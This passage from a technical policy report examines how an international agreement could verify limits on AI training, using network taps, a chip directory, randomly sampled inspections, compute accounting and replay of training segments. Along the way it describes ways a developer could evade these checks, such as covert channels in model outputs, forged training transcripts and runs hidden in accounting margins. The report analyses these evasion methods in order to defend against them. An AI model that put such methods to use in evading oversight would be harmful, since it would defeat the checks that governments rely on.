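Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre itself. The taps can record all the instructions and data that enter and all the results that leave, provided there is no other way in or out. They do not record what the chips compute in between, so a developer could still run a forbidden job inside the data centre, though the taps would make it hard to get the results out.

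A developer might still be able to smuggle data out of a monitored cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes an edge device that removes many hidden channels by rewriting the spare fields in packet headers and releasing packets on a fixed schedule. The largest remaining channel is the small variation in a model's answers that replay has to tolerate. In the worst case, where the developer controls every answer, it could hide about 40 megabits a second in the answers of a 200,000-chip cluster serving users at full capacity. That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. More exact replay would shrink this channel.

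Edge taps are less useful for checking a training run, because they may record the training data going in and the finished model coming out but miss the checkpoints that replay starts from. Those checkpoints travel over networks inside the data centre. A tap on the storage network would record which datasets the chips read and which checkpoints they saved. A tap on the network between the chips would record the gradients they exchange. These networks carry far more data than the edge, so Cankaya expects taps there to record random samples, at an estimated 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's cost. Optical splitters can copy light from a fibre, but it is uncertain whether enough light would remain for the connection to work. Splitters do not work on the copper cables that join chips over short distances, so tapping those would need help from the makers of the switches or signal repeaters.

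Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose recording the traffic between servers during training. The trainer would commit to hashes of intermediate results at every step, and a separate record of the network traffic would tie those hashes to work that really took place. A physical tap belonging to the auditor could copy and hash the traffic, or a programmable network card in the developer's own servers could do the hashing and attest to its own firmware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let early adopters use the cards because they can work in existing clusters, but the verifier would have to trust the cards' firmware and supply chain. They think only the physical tap is good enough against a well-resourced opponent.

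Neither method captures the traffic inside a server, where the chips exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Developers often split the work of each layer of a model among the chips in one server, and the auditor would have no independent record of that part of the computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the chips might hash and attest to this traffic using a trusted execution environment, but NVIDIA's current version is too slow and lacks the necessary interface. This approach would also require trusting the chipmaker, which taps are meant to avoid.

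Even the traffic between servers is hard to match to a transcript. NVIDIA's communication software arranges the data differently depending on its settings, and the packets often contain partial sums of gradients that aren't in the transcript. The developer would have to use a fixed, documented format, supplied either by NVIDIA or by a modified version of its software that others maintained.

### How the two layers compare

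Baker and colleagues rate features inside the chip as the most transparent way to see what it is doing, and think they could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They also think these features have worse security problems than network taps, including suppliers that the verifier does not trust, and warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. Researchers would need a way to check that a manufactured chip matches its published design, and the makers of leading AI chips would have to adopt open designs. Network taps can work with existing chips, but nobody has yet shown how to verify from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the declared work.

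Baker and colleagues place flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, in the network-tap layer. These proposed open designs would add verification hardware beside the AI chip, where it could check the data the chip exchanges. They are meant to be flexible enough that the parties could change the rules without changing the hardware. FlexHEGs are among the strongest forms of tap and could monitor more than a device at the edge of a data centre, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chip. An open design would make states less dependent on a few companies, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect it to take longer than ordinary custom hardware because countries would first have to agree on the design.

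### What each method needs, and how soon

Taps shift much of the work from chipmakers to guards. Shavit's inspectors need only occasional access to a sample of chips, but a single unmonitored cable could defeat a scheme that relies on taps. *A system overview* calls for continuous monitoring of who enters the building, which devices they touch, the taps' cabling and the outer perimeter, plus sensors for suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would also make random checks of the optical parts and seals. They would come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another, because the developer has to worry that some may be spies.

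| Method | Chipmakers and suppliers | Guards and inspectors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots by firmware | Chipmaker must write and sign logging firmware; verifier must trust the chip's supply chain | Inspectors check sampled chips for tampering | No estimate from Shavit |
| Taps at the edge | No change to AI chips; each side supplies its own processors | Continuous monitoring of the site | Target of weeks or months to deploy |
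| Taps inside the data centre | Copper links need help from makers of switches or repeaters | Continuous monitoring, with more cabling to check | At least a year before manufacture for copper |
| Attested network cards | Verifier must trust the card's firmware and maker | Someone must check that traffic passes through the cards | About three years for a proof of concept of the whole scheme |
| FlexHEGs | Redesigned hardware beside the chip, from an agreed open design | Both sides must be able to check the devices | Probably longer than the six to ten years for custom verification chips |

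Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would take six to ten years, the figure in the last row, to design, make and certify verification chips and install them across clusters. Scher and Thiergart estimate three to five years for security features inside AI chips, but either would be slow for governments that wanted an agreement soon. The weeks or months for edge taps are a requirement that *A system overview* sets for its design, and nobody has yet tested the complete device in hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It could consist of one server, one tap and one machine to check the results. A test on that scale would show whether the two sides' devices can check each other, but checking a large training run also requires taps on the much faster networks inside the data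 centre. For those networks, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want an openly designed tap that can hash at least 400 gigabits a second, which they list as an unsolved problem.

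## Accounting for every chip and all of its computing time

Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips and runs them for 30 days, for a total of 300,000 chip-days. It declares two training runs that used a total of 180,000 chip-days, and both pass replay. Because replay cannot find undeclared runs, the verifier does not know whether the other 120,000 chip-days were spent answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The verifier also does not know whether the developer owns another 10,000 undeclared chips.

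Compute accounting is meant to close both gaps. The verifier needs a complete list of chips, then checks that declared work explains nearly all of the time they ran, so that too little is left for a run that breaks the rule. Baker and colleagues chose to count computing because AI chips are specialised and large collections of them are hard to conceal. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms are easy to hide because they take up very little space.

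### The chip directory

A group of governments could start the list of chips at the factory by filming the key machines in each plant and counting what comes out. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, which efficient AI chips require. A new plant would be hard to open unnoticed because governments can watch who buys lithography machines, which it would need to print circuits onto silicon.

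The silicon wafers then go to other companies, which cut them up and package the chips. There are more of these companies, so every handover must be recorded, and if a batch disappears, the last recorded holder is responsible. When a chip reaches its buyer, the directory links its unique number to that owner, who must report any resale or damage. If an owner reports losing a large number of chips, the governments can investigate. Shavit would exempt individuals who buy only a few chips.

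Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Methods for training across many sites are improving, so a state could spread a forbidden run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. The inspectors' count and the cameras described earlier would show whether any chip had left its site. Newer chips might also allow location checks by signing replies to servers around the world, as the delay in each reply would limit how far away the chip could be. But a state that extracted the chip's secret key could leave another device at the declared site to answer in its place.

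Chips sold before the directory existed are the weakest part of the scheme. Inspectors choose chips from the directory, so any chip missing from it would not be inspected. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps confirm the locations and owners of many of these older chips afterwards. A state might worry that a rival could use the directory to pick military targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk.

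### An inspection, step by step

In Shavit's design, the directory tells the verifier which chips it can ask to see:

1. The verifier draws serial numbers at random and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner admits an inspector to the data centre, or removes the server holding the chip, takes out its storage drives and ships it to a neutral site.
3. The inspector checks the serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip. A match shows that this is the right chip and that the owner has not secretly resold it.
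4. The inspector reads the hashes of model weights that the firmware has stored on the chip.
5. The inspector looks for physical tampering, above all with the mechanism that stops the chip from running unsigned firmware.

The owner must then account for each hash with a training transcript. This applies even to small experiments, because a hash doesn't reveal whether the fragment of weights came from a large model or a small one. A rule about the largest runs therefore requires owners to keep records of all training on monitored chips. Shavit would like researchers to find a simpler way to prove that a chip took part only in a short run.

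Visiting the data centre is cheaper when it holds several of the sampled chips. Shipping a chip to a neutral site proves only that the owner can deliver it. The chip may have spent the previous week at an undeclared site, so the verifier would need to set a short delivery deadline and rely heavily on the stored hashes.

### How many chips to inspect

The estimate of 232 inspectors, described earlier, comes from a formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

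s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] · (T_m/T)

Shavit applies it to Chinchilla-280B, a projected larger version of the language model Chinchilla, with these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips inspected in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of run, in operations, above which the rule applies | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
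| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an H100) |
| T | Length of the run in days | 30 |
| T_m | Length of the monitoring period in days | 30 |
| C | Chips in the pool | 10,000,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

A run of H operations lasting T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, in this case about 3,820. A chip drawn at random from ten million therefore has a probability of 0.000382 of being one of them. Snapshots come at random times, so a chip that has worked for the whole period holds at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 0.95. A single inspection therefore exposes the run with probability 0.000382 × 0.95, or 0.000363. To reduce the chance of missing the run to 10%, inspectors must check log(0.1)/log(1 − 0.000363), or about 6,340 chips every 30 days, which is about 77,000 a year. Shavit's higher figure of 232,000 assumes chips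 three times as fast, so the run could use a third as many.

The factor T_m/T accounts for runs longer than one monitoring period. If the developer stretches the same run over 90 days, it needs only a third as many chips, but inspectors get three chances to find one, so the number of inspections needed per period hardly changes. Shavit calculates that even a run 100 times longer would lower the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time does not help the developer either. If it finished the run in ten days on 11,460 chips, only 63% of them would hold a snapshot. But the run would use three times as many chips, so each inspection would be about twice as likely to expose it.

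A developer can hide a run better by borrowing chips. A government could make several companies each contribute a small share of their chips to one run, and an inspector who audited only one company would see very little of it. Shavit therefore proposes treating all the world's chips as a single pool. Detecting the same run takes 771 inspections a year in a pool of 100,000 chips and a hundred times as many in a pool of ten million.

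The regime would also need staff to maintain the directory, ship servers and run the replays, because the 232 inspectors would only examine chips. At 1,000 chips a year, each inspector would have to examine about four every working day and check them for tampering, so the chips would probably have to be brought to a central site.

### The sum with larger pools and larger runs

The last three rows of the next table are new calculations from assumed inputs, not published estimates. They assume a pool of 20 million chips that are, on average, twice as fast as an H100. Given the shipments described earlier, 20 million is a plausible round number for 2026.

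The table uses 4 × 10²⁶ operations for a frontier run (one of the largest of its time), roughly what 100,000 H100s would do in 90 days at half their rated speed. Baker and colleagues put frontier development near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, so this figure is probably low by now. H is half the size of the run because Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H.

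| Case | Chips in the pool | H (operations) | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, Chinchilla-280B | 10 million, H100 speed | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 77,000 | 77 |
| Shavit, faster chips | 10 million, 3 × H100 speed | 10²⁵ | 232,000 | 232 |
| Frontier run | 20 million, 2 × H100 speed | 2 × 10²⁶ | 15,000 | 15 |
| Limit at the EU's threshold | 20 million, 2 × H100 speed | 10²⁵ | 306,000 | 306 |
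| Limit in MIRI's draft treaty | 20 million, 2 × H100 speed | 10²⁴ | 3.1 million | 3,100 |

Fifteen inspectors could find a frontier run, because it occupies so many chips. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ operations would take slightly more inspectors than the IAEA had in 2021. A limit of 10²⁴ would take about eleven times as many as the IAEA had, and those inspectors would examine 15% of the world's chips every year. At that point it may be cheaper to gather the chips at monitored sites, as MIRI proposes, than to sample them wherever they are. These figures would double if the pool of chips doubled. They would halve if real runs reached only half the rated speed of their chips, because the formula assumes full speed.

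### Adding up the hours

Shavit's inspections need firmware that logs what each chip does. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to account for computing from outside the chip, using sensors that measure things like its power draw. In each, the verifier estimates how much computing took place in total and how much of it can be accounted for by the declared workloads, then compares the two.

The simplest method is to count hours. An electricity meter on each server shows when its chips were active. For each declared workload, the verifier divides the number of operations by the number a chip could perform in an hour at the best efficiency the developer could have achieved. This gives the chip-hours the workload should have needed. Any active hours beyond the total for all declared workloads are unexplained.

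A harder method uses the power draw to estimate the number of operations. Let P(t) be the power a chip draws at time t, and E(t) the number of operations it gets from each joule of energy at that moment. Between times t₁ and t₂ the chip did

N = ∫ P(t) · E(t) dt

operations. Measuring P is easy, but E depends on the kind of work. Chips also use energy to move data and lose some as leakage, and when the clock speed rises, power rises faster than output. Even the weather has a small effect: when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues think the verifier might only be able to narrow a chip's activity down to a menu of possibilities, such as one number of operations if it was training and another if it was answering questions.

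If a server's readings fit more than one workload, a developer could use the ambiguity to under-report its work. Suppose the readings from one server fit either 100 units of workload A or 200 of B, and those from a second server fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer could claim that it ran A on the first server and B on the second, for a total of 200 units, when it had done the reverse and produced 400. The verifier can prevent this by requiring the developer to match workloads to servers in the way that yields the most total units.

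Duplicated operations complicate the method further. During training, a chip often discards an intermediate result and recalculates it later, because fetching it from memory would take longer. The hardware performs the calculation twice, but the declared size of the run includes it only once. Suppose an honest developer declares 10²⁵ operations and its chips perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ because of recalculation. If the verifier allows only 10% for repeats, 10²⁴ operations remain unexplained. The parties could agree to limit or ban recalculation, but a ban would make training much less efficient. The problem hardly arises when a finished model answers questions, because chips then normally do each calculation once.

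The third method relies on each workload's physical signature, such as the way its power draw or network traffic rises and falls. The verifier counts only the hours in which the chips showed the signature of the declared work. It could learn that signature by running the same workload on similar chips in a trusted cluster, though a manufacturer might have built those chips to mislead it. A developer might also find a way to do the declared work in fewer hours while keeping the same signature. The supply-current experiment mentioned earlier showed that the readings for declared and hidden work can overlap.

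### How much could hide in the margin

The margin of error depends mainly on workload modelling, or predicting how efficiently a particular program can run on particular chips. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical speed that it reaches, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, and that about 50% is common in training. The verifier could look up what similar workloads have achieved on similar machines, or build a theoretical model of the cluster, but Baker and colleagues warn that significant error bars may remain.

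If a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, it has 7.2 million chip-hours to account for. Suppose it declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilisation, the run needs 6.9 million chip-hours, which is almost the whole total. If the verifier thinks 50% was achievable, the run accounts for only 5.6 million, and the missing 1.6 million would be enough for another run of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly nine times as many as were used to train GPT-3. The developer may be hiding such a run, or its engineers may have written slow code.

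To catch cheating, the verifier has to assume high efficiency, which puts honest developers who don't reach it at a disadvantage. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help these developers improve their code, perhaps with compensation. Helping a rival state this way would mean handing over technology, though Baker and colleagues expect the gains to be limited.

Better sensors would reduce only part of the error. A few ordinary meters could measure a whole data centre, but the verifier would have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip could mean redesigning the server to fit a device between the chip and its power supply, and the regime might need millions of these devices. Inspectors would also have to check for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

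The margin also grows with the number of chips, while the size of a forbidden run stays the same. If the verifier could account for 95% of all computing, a company with 100,000 H100s would have the equivalent of 5,000 chips unaccounted for. In 90 days at half speed, those chips could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU's threshold. For the whole pool of 20 million chips, 5% is a million chips, ten times as many as the frontier run above would use. Baker and colleagues therefore think that methods from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computing. Random inspection of chip logs is less exposed to this problem, because a single hash that the owner cannot explain is evidence by itself, so the verifier does not have to add up the hours. But that method relies on the chip's own firmware.

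### Why accounting and replay need each other

If the verifier had only sensors, the developer in the first example could invent a workload of 120,000 chip-days to fill the gap. Replay makes this difficult because the invented workload has to produce the declared results when someone repeats part of it. The register of chip activity that Scher and Thiergart propose also combines sensors with replay. The operator's last step is to argue that too few unverified hours remain for a violation, which they call "non-trivial" for most methods of identifying what a chip was doing.

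Replay can confirm a declared result without showing how much computing time the developer spent on it. A developer could run a workload once and declare it several times. It could also submit code with calculations that don't affect the result and skip them on its own chips, or declare that a large model had answered users' questions when a method needing much less computation could predict the answers. In each case the replayed results would match, and the developer would have chip time left for other work. Baker and colleagues propose searching the declarations for duplicates, inspecting the code for useless calculations, and requiring the developer to reproduce intermediate results as well as final ones. They consider the useless calculations the hardest to detect.

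Accounting in turn helps replay by limiting the computing that a developer can spend on forging a transcript. If declared work fills almost every hour, the developer has little capacity left for forgery unless it disguises the forgery as other work.

The verifier therefore has to check far more than training, because any workload it cannot confirm leaves hours unexplained. These workloads include answering users' questions with finished models and running simulations unrelated to AI. The verifier could check a physics simulation much as it would a training run, by repeating the calculation between two saved states, or the developer could move such work to ordinary processors outside the regime. It could check the answers given to users by rerunning a random sample, but someone would have to store the questions and answers until then. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add around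 0.01% to the cost of the computing. Privacy is the larger obstacle, and they suggest deleting the data within days or letting large customers hold their own.

A developer might also combine a few unexplained hours on listed chips with a small number of unlisted ones. Baker and colleagues would therefore set the limit for each check below the overall threshold, for example at half of it, so that two violations just under their limits could not add up to a forbidden run.

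## Repeating a sampled segment and deciding whether it matches

Compute accounting treats a declared workload as explained only once replay has confirmed it. The regime therefore depends on comparing the weights the developer recorded with the weights the verifier gets by repeating the work. These will rarely be identical, so the parties have to agree on how close is close enough. They also have to agree on what a match proves about the original run and whose machines should repeat the work.

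### One replay from start to finish

In outline, the developer hands over hashes of its transcript, the verifier draws segments, and a trusted cluster repeats them. Shavit fills in the practical steps in an appendix:

1. During training, the developer records all the randomness it uses, so that someone with similar chips could repeat the work.
2. It sends a separate hash for each checkpoint and each piece of data, and states which transcript accounts for each weight snapshot that a chip has logged.
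3. To help the verifier choose segments, the developer may have to reveal how far the weights moved between checkpoints. It could prove those distances without revealing the weights.
4. The verifier gives the cluster the hashes for the chosen segments, the developer loads the records, and the cluster confirms that the two match.
5. The cluster starts from the first checkpoint, W(i), runs the k recorded steps to get new weights, W′(i+k), and compares them with the recorded checkpoint, W(i+k).

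The comparison comes down to one number. The cluster subtracts each repeated weight from the recorded one, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The segment passes if this distance is below the tolerance ε:

‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

Suppose a model has only three weights, recorded as 0.50, −1.20 and 0.30, and the replay gives 0.51, −1.20 and 0.28. The distance between the recorded and replayed weights is √(0.0001 + 0 + 0.0004), or about 0.022, so the segment passes if ε is 0.05 and fails if it is 0.01. Cryptographers also use ε for the unrelated deterrence factor described earlier.

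The cluster can test a chip's snapshot in the same way. It reruns the training up to the step when the chip took the snapshot, extracts the part of the model that the chip held, and measures the distance between that part and the snapshot.

Shavit warns that keeping a training run repeatable is technically difficult. Researchers often struggle to repeat their own runs, and doing so is even harder when two models train together, as when one learns from scores the other produces.

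### How long a segment should be

Storing checkpoints and replaying long segments both become expensive for very large models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one copy of its weights takes up 810 gigabytes, and they assume 100,000 training steps in their cost estimate for a run of this size. A checkpoint also needs the optimiser's state. With Adam, a common optimiser that keeps two running totals for every weight, a checkpoint would take up about 4 terabytes.

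The next table is a new calculation from these figures, assuming a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed.

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints saved | Storage | Time to replay one segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 400 terabytes | 9 days |
| 100 | 1,000 | 4,000 terabytes | 21 hours |
| 10 | 10,000 | 40,000 terabytes | 2 hours |

A single segment of 1,000 steps takes more computation than training GPT-3 did. A "small" trusted cluster for frontier models would therefore need hundreds or thousands of modern chips, unless the developer saved checkpoints often.

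Shorter segments also give the verifier better odds of finding a discrepancy, because replaying ten segments of 100 steps takes as much computing as replaying one of 1,000 but samples ten places in the run instead of one. Small errors build up over fewer steps in a shorter segment, so the parties can agree on a smaller ε.

The developer could avoid most of the storage by hashing the weights often, keeping only a few full checkpoints, and recomputing the others when the verifier asks for them. This works only if the recomputed weights are identical to the originals, so that their hashes match, and in ordinary training they are not.

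Replay can also use much smaller units. In their proposals for network taps, Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning individual kernels, the small programs that chips execute. The tap would record the data entering and leaving the chips, making it harder for the developer to fabricate either.

### Why two repetitions differ

Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

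An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, often in whatever order its threads finish, so rounding errors differ between repetitions. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so the original run and its repetition slowly drift apart. Using another type of chip, or dividing the work among a different number of chips, also changes the order of the additions. This matters for replay because the trusted cluster will usually be much smaller than the one that trained the model.

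Baker and colleagues describe two ways to deal with the differences. The parties can model them statistically and accept any result within the expected range, or they can control their causes so the result is always the same.

### Accepting a tolerance

To set ε, the parties could repeat honest segments many times, measure how widely the results spread, and choose a value just outside that range. This works if the spread is small compared with the effect of cheating. Baker and colleagues say that the spread appears to have been this small in some training experiments, at least the part caused by random hardware behaviour.

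The spread depends on the chips, the model and the number of steps, so the parties would have to measure it again for each new kind of run. They would also have to accept some false alarms. If an honest segment fails once in 10,000 replays and the verifier replays 1,000 segments a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% each year. A larger ε would make false alarms rarer, but it would also make forgery easier, because an invented checkpoint only has to fall within the permitted distance.

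As with chip snapshots, hashes can't be compared if the check allows a tolerance, so the developer has to load the checkpoints from both the start and the end of the segment into the cluster.

### What an exact match costs

If repeating a segment always gave identical weights, the cluster could hash its result and compare it with the hash the developer submitted during training. The parties would not need to negotiate a permitted distance ε, which a forger could exploit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues need exact repetition for their zero-knowledge proofs, so they measured how much it slows training.

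They trained a version of Llama with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips and forced the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. The slowdown depended on the length of the texts the model processed, measured in tokens (words or parts of words):

| Length of text | Ordinary training, per step | Exactly repeatable training, per step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 milliseconds | 540.3 milliseconds | 1.6% |
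| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 milliseconds | 1,038.0 milliseconds | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 milliseconds | 1,222.0 milliseconds | 8.2% |

Most of the slowdown came from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. Fixing the order in ordinary matrix multiplication added about 0.8%, and communication between the chips added almost nothing. Newer attention software reduces the slowdown further. However, the slowdown grows with the length of the text, and the tests stopped at 8,192 tokens.

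Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that exact reproducibility would cost between 1.6 and 8.2 million dollars for a training run that costs 100 million dollars. They applied percentages from eight chips to a run that used more than 16,000.

Larger runs also divide the work in ways that the test did not include. In tensor parallelism, the chips in one server share the calculations for each layer of the model and then perform an all-reduce, which adds up their partial results and gives every chip the total. NVIDIA's fast default method for this did not give repeatable results for messages above 128 megabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found two settings that did, but one cut the bandwidth between the chips by 64% and the other by 89%, which they call unusable.

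It is unclear how much this would slow a real run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that the better setting could make each step 6–10% longer. They argue that the effect is probably small in practice, because chips can communicate while they calculate and a 100-megabyte message would take only 0.6 milliseconds. But that message is smaller than the size at which the problem appeared, and they have not tested the combination in a complete training run. They propose writing a special all-reduce program for the fixed group of eight chips, which could be repeatable without losing speed.

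There are few measurements of this overhead from commercial training. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines reportedly use software that makes their production runs exactly repeatable. Thinking Machines reportedly puts the overhead at 5%, while DeepSeek describes it as minimal. Both fit the range measured on eight chips. If they are right, overhead is a weaker objection to exact replay than it seemed in 2023, when Shavit thought that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%.

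### Recording the order instead of fixing it

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the developer keep its fast software and record everything that affects the rounding, including the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among the chips, and how many requests it processed together. The verifier's computers would then imitate the original order of addition, even on different hardware.

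When a finished model answers questions, only the last of these items changes from moment to moment, so the record is small. The developer would still have to avoid operations whose order depends on which thread finishes first, since nobody could reconstruct that order afterwards.

This method has worked in a demonstration where Qwen3 4B, a small language model, answered questions. The software was not built for speed, and the demonstration did not repeat any training. Imitating a training run on 16,000 chips would be a much larger task, because the verifier would have to reproduce the order in which thousands of machines combined their gradients. For training, the options that have been measured are therefore still allowing a tolerance or using software that fixes the order.

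### What a match proves

Baker and colleagues, following earlier research on training data, say a verifier has to establish that a declaration is both faithful and unique. A declaration is faithful if running it gives the declared results, and unique if the only practical way to produce such a declaration is to do the work. A matching segment is direct evidence only of faithfulness.

Replay grew out of proof-of-learning, a scheme by Jia and colleagues that does not guarantee uniqueness. Its verifier checks that the starting weights look random and replays a few segments, but later researchers forged transcripts that passed. As of 2023, the known protocols were all heuristic, meaning they could catch the forgeries their designers had thought of but came with no proof that others were impossible. Baker and colleagues still described the available methods this way in 2025.

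These weaknesses matter more in governance, where the verifier has to establish what the developer really did. In an ownership dispute, it is enough to produce a plausible training history that only the real trainer could have produced. An inspector has to rule out any other plausible history, because the developer could use it to hide a violation. In the simplest case, the developer could claim that the weights in a chip's snapshot were the random starting weights and that no training had yet taken place.

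### Proof-of-Training-Transcript

Shavit calls the stricter requirement Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A protocol of this kind has two parts: rules for how the developer trains and what it records, and a test that the verifier applies to the record. It has to meet three conditions:

- **Honest records pass.** The test accepts a true transcript with a probability close to one.
- **The test is cheap.** A protocol is *J*-efficient if the test takes at most *J* of computing time.
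- **Forgery is expensive.** A protocol is *F*-hard if nobody who spends less than *F* of computing time can produce a false transcript that passes with more than a set probability, even if they start from the true one.

Suppose *J* is 1% of the computing used for the original run and *F* is 300%. The verifier could then check a run of 10²⁵ operations with 10²³ operations. A developer who wanted a false transcript with a good chance of passing would have to perform at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on top of the forbidden run.

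The set probability in the third condition works like the deterrence factor. If it is 80%, every forgery that takes little compute has at least a 20% chance of failing the test. Whether that is enough to deter the developer depends on what the developer stands to lose.

The definition also covers only transcripts that differ substantially from the true one, so the parties have to choose how many pieces of data must change, or how much the settings must change, before a transcript counts as false. A developer who replaces a handful of documents among billions may stay below that limit, so even a perfect protocol of this kind could not enforce a ban on using a very small set of data.

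These conditions are harder to meet than those of proof-of-learning because a rule-breaking developer, unlike a thief, has the true transcript and may spend heavily on a forgery. The verifier may also have only a chip's snapshot, which covers a fragment of the model, and a forger might invent a different model that contains the same fragment. Shavit suspects, but does not prove, that this would be no easier than forging the whole transcript if the fragment contains weights from more than one layer, because the forger would have to invent a training history for the fragment from nothing, make up data that produced exactly the right gradients, or give the false layers around it a believable history of their own.

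The verifier has some advantages too. The developer must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run, so the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The developer could also be required to commit to its settings and data before training starts, when it cannot know which weights a chip will later log. It therefore could not design a false transcript that ends at those weights.

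Compute accounting also limits how much compute a forger can use, which Baker and colleagues say brings the problem closer to the original proof-of-learning. But accounting relies on replay, so a weakness in either method weakens the other.

### Adding constraints to the replay

Baker and colleagues call their own version partial workload re-execution with constraints. The verifier replays random samples to test whether the declaration is faithful, and then applies further requirements that a false declaration would find hard to meet. For training, these include:

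| Constraint | What the verifier requires | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Starting weights from a verifiably random source | Training only |
| Random data order | An order the developer could not choose | Does not suit data generated during training |
| Limited computing | Accounting that leaves little capacity for forgery | Needs accurate accounting |
| Intermediate results | Replay also reproduces gradients and values inside the model | Probably needs close control of rounding |
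| Independent records | Replay reproduces values logged by chips or network taps | Needs trustworthy logs |
| Timing | Evidence that certain values existed by a certain time | May require changes to the workload |
| Normal progress | No sudden jumps in the weights, and improvement at the usual rate | The usual patterns are imprecise |
| Response to changes | Altering the data, weights or method has the expected effect | Needs extra computing |
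| Ordinary code | A program with the structure of normal training | May restrict new methods |

Baker and colleagues regard random data order as one of the most powerful defences, because it breaks any forgery that depends on a carefully arranged sequence. Training methods that show a model easier material first would allow only limited shuffling. Baker and colleagues also include a check on whether the model remembers the data it has most recently seen, as one of several ways to test whether the declared data are the real data.

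To check timing, the verifier could send the developer an unpredictable number during the run and require later results to depend on it. Results that depend on the number could not have existed before it arrived. This would make it much harder for a developer to prepare a false history in advance or rewrite the real one later.

The requirement for ordinary code deals with a basic weakness of replay. A developer could hide the final weights of a segment in the "training data" and write a program that copies them into place. The program would reproduce the checkpoint perfectly, every time, without training anything. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer's code should have to follow the structure of gradient descent, the step-by-step method described at the start:

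W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g(1), …, g(i))

Here g(i) is the gradient at step i, and u is a simple rule that turns the gradients so far into a change in the weights. The developer would submit separate functions for running the model, calculating the gradient and updating the weights. The verifier would connect them and keep them isolated from one another. It could check the gradient by substituting a calculation known to be correct, and limit the update rule to, say, 10,000 characters of code, too few to hide billions of weights.

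The developer might have to submit two versions of its program, one divided into parts for inspection and the other as fast as the version it actually used, and show that they give similar results. The verifier would still need to examine the function that runs the model, which the rules restrict less than the other functions.

Baker and colleagues say that it is unclear which constraints would be enough to prevent forgery, and that researchers have tested them only in a limited way. Each constraint blocks a known method of forgery, but a government would have to decide how much to rely on them before anyone has proved that no other method would work.

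### A cluster both sides trust

Shavit's trusted cluster is meant to protect both the verifier's result and the developer's secrets. It would have no connection to outside networks and no permanent storage. A third party could run it, or both sides could oversee it together. The US Census Bureau similarly runs secure data centres where researchers can study confidential records without taking them away.

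A cluster that both sides trust gives the most complete evidence for the least disclosure, but it is difficult to build. To avoid differences between hardware, Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each type of AI chip, which would multiply the work.

Shavit also suggests a way to shrink the neutral cluster. The verifier could ask the developer for more detail about a segment, such as several sets of weights between two checkpoints, each with a lower error than the last. The developer would recompute them in its own data centre, and the cluster would only check the answers. Researchers would first have to find questions that a developer with a false transcript could not answer.

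### Machines only one side trusts

If the verifier supplies the machines, it can see exactly which program, weights and data they use. This gives it strong evidence about the declared run, though it may still have to work out what a deliberately obscure program does. The developer has to load its secrets onto a rival's hardware, so it would want to control everything that leaves the room.

Limiting how fast data could leak would protect a model's weights better than the training methods behind them. Suppose hidden signals could carry one kilobit a second out of the room. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak. A one-megabyte description of how the developer trained it would take a little over two hours. Users' private conversations, if the machines had to replay them, are also small enough to leak quickly.

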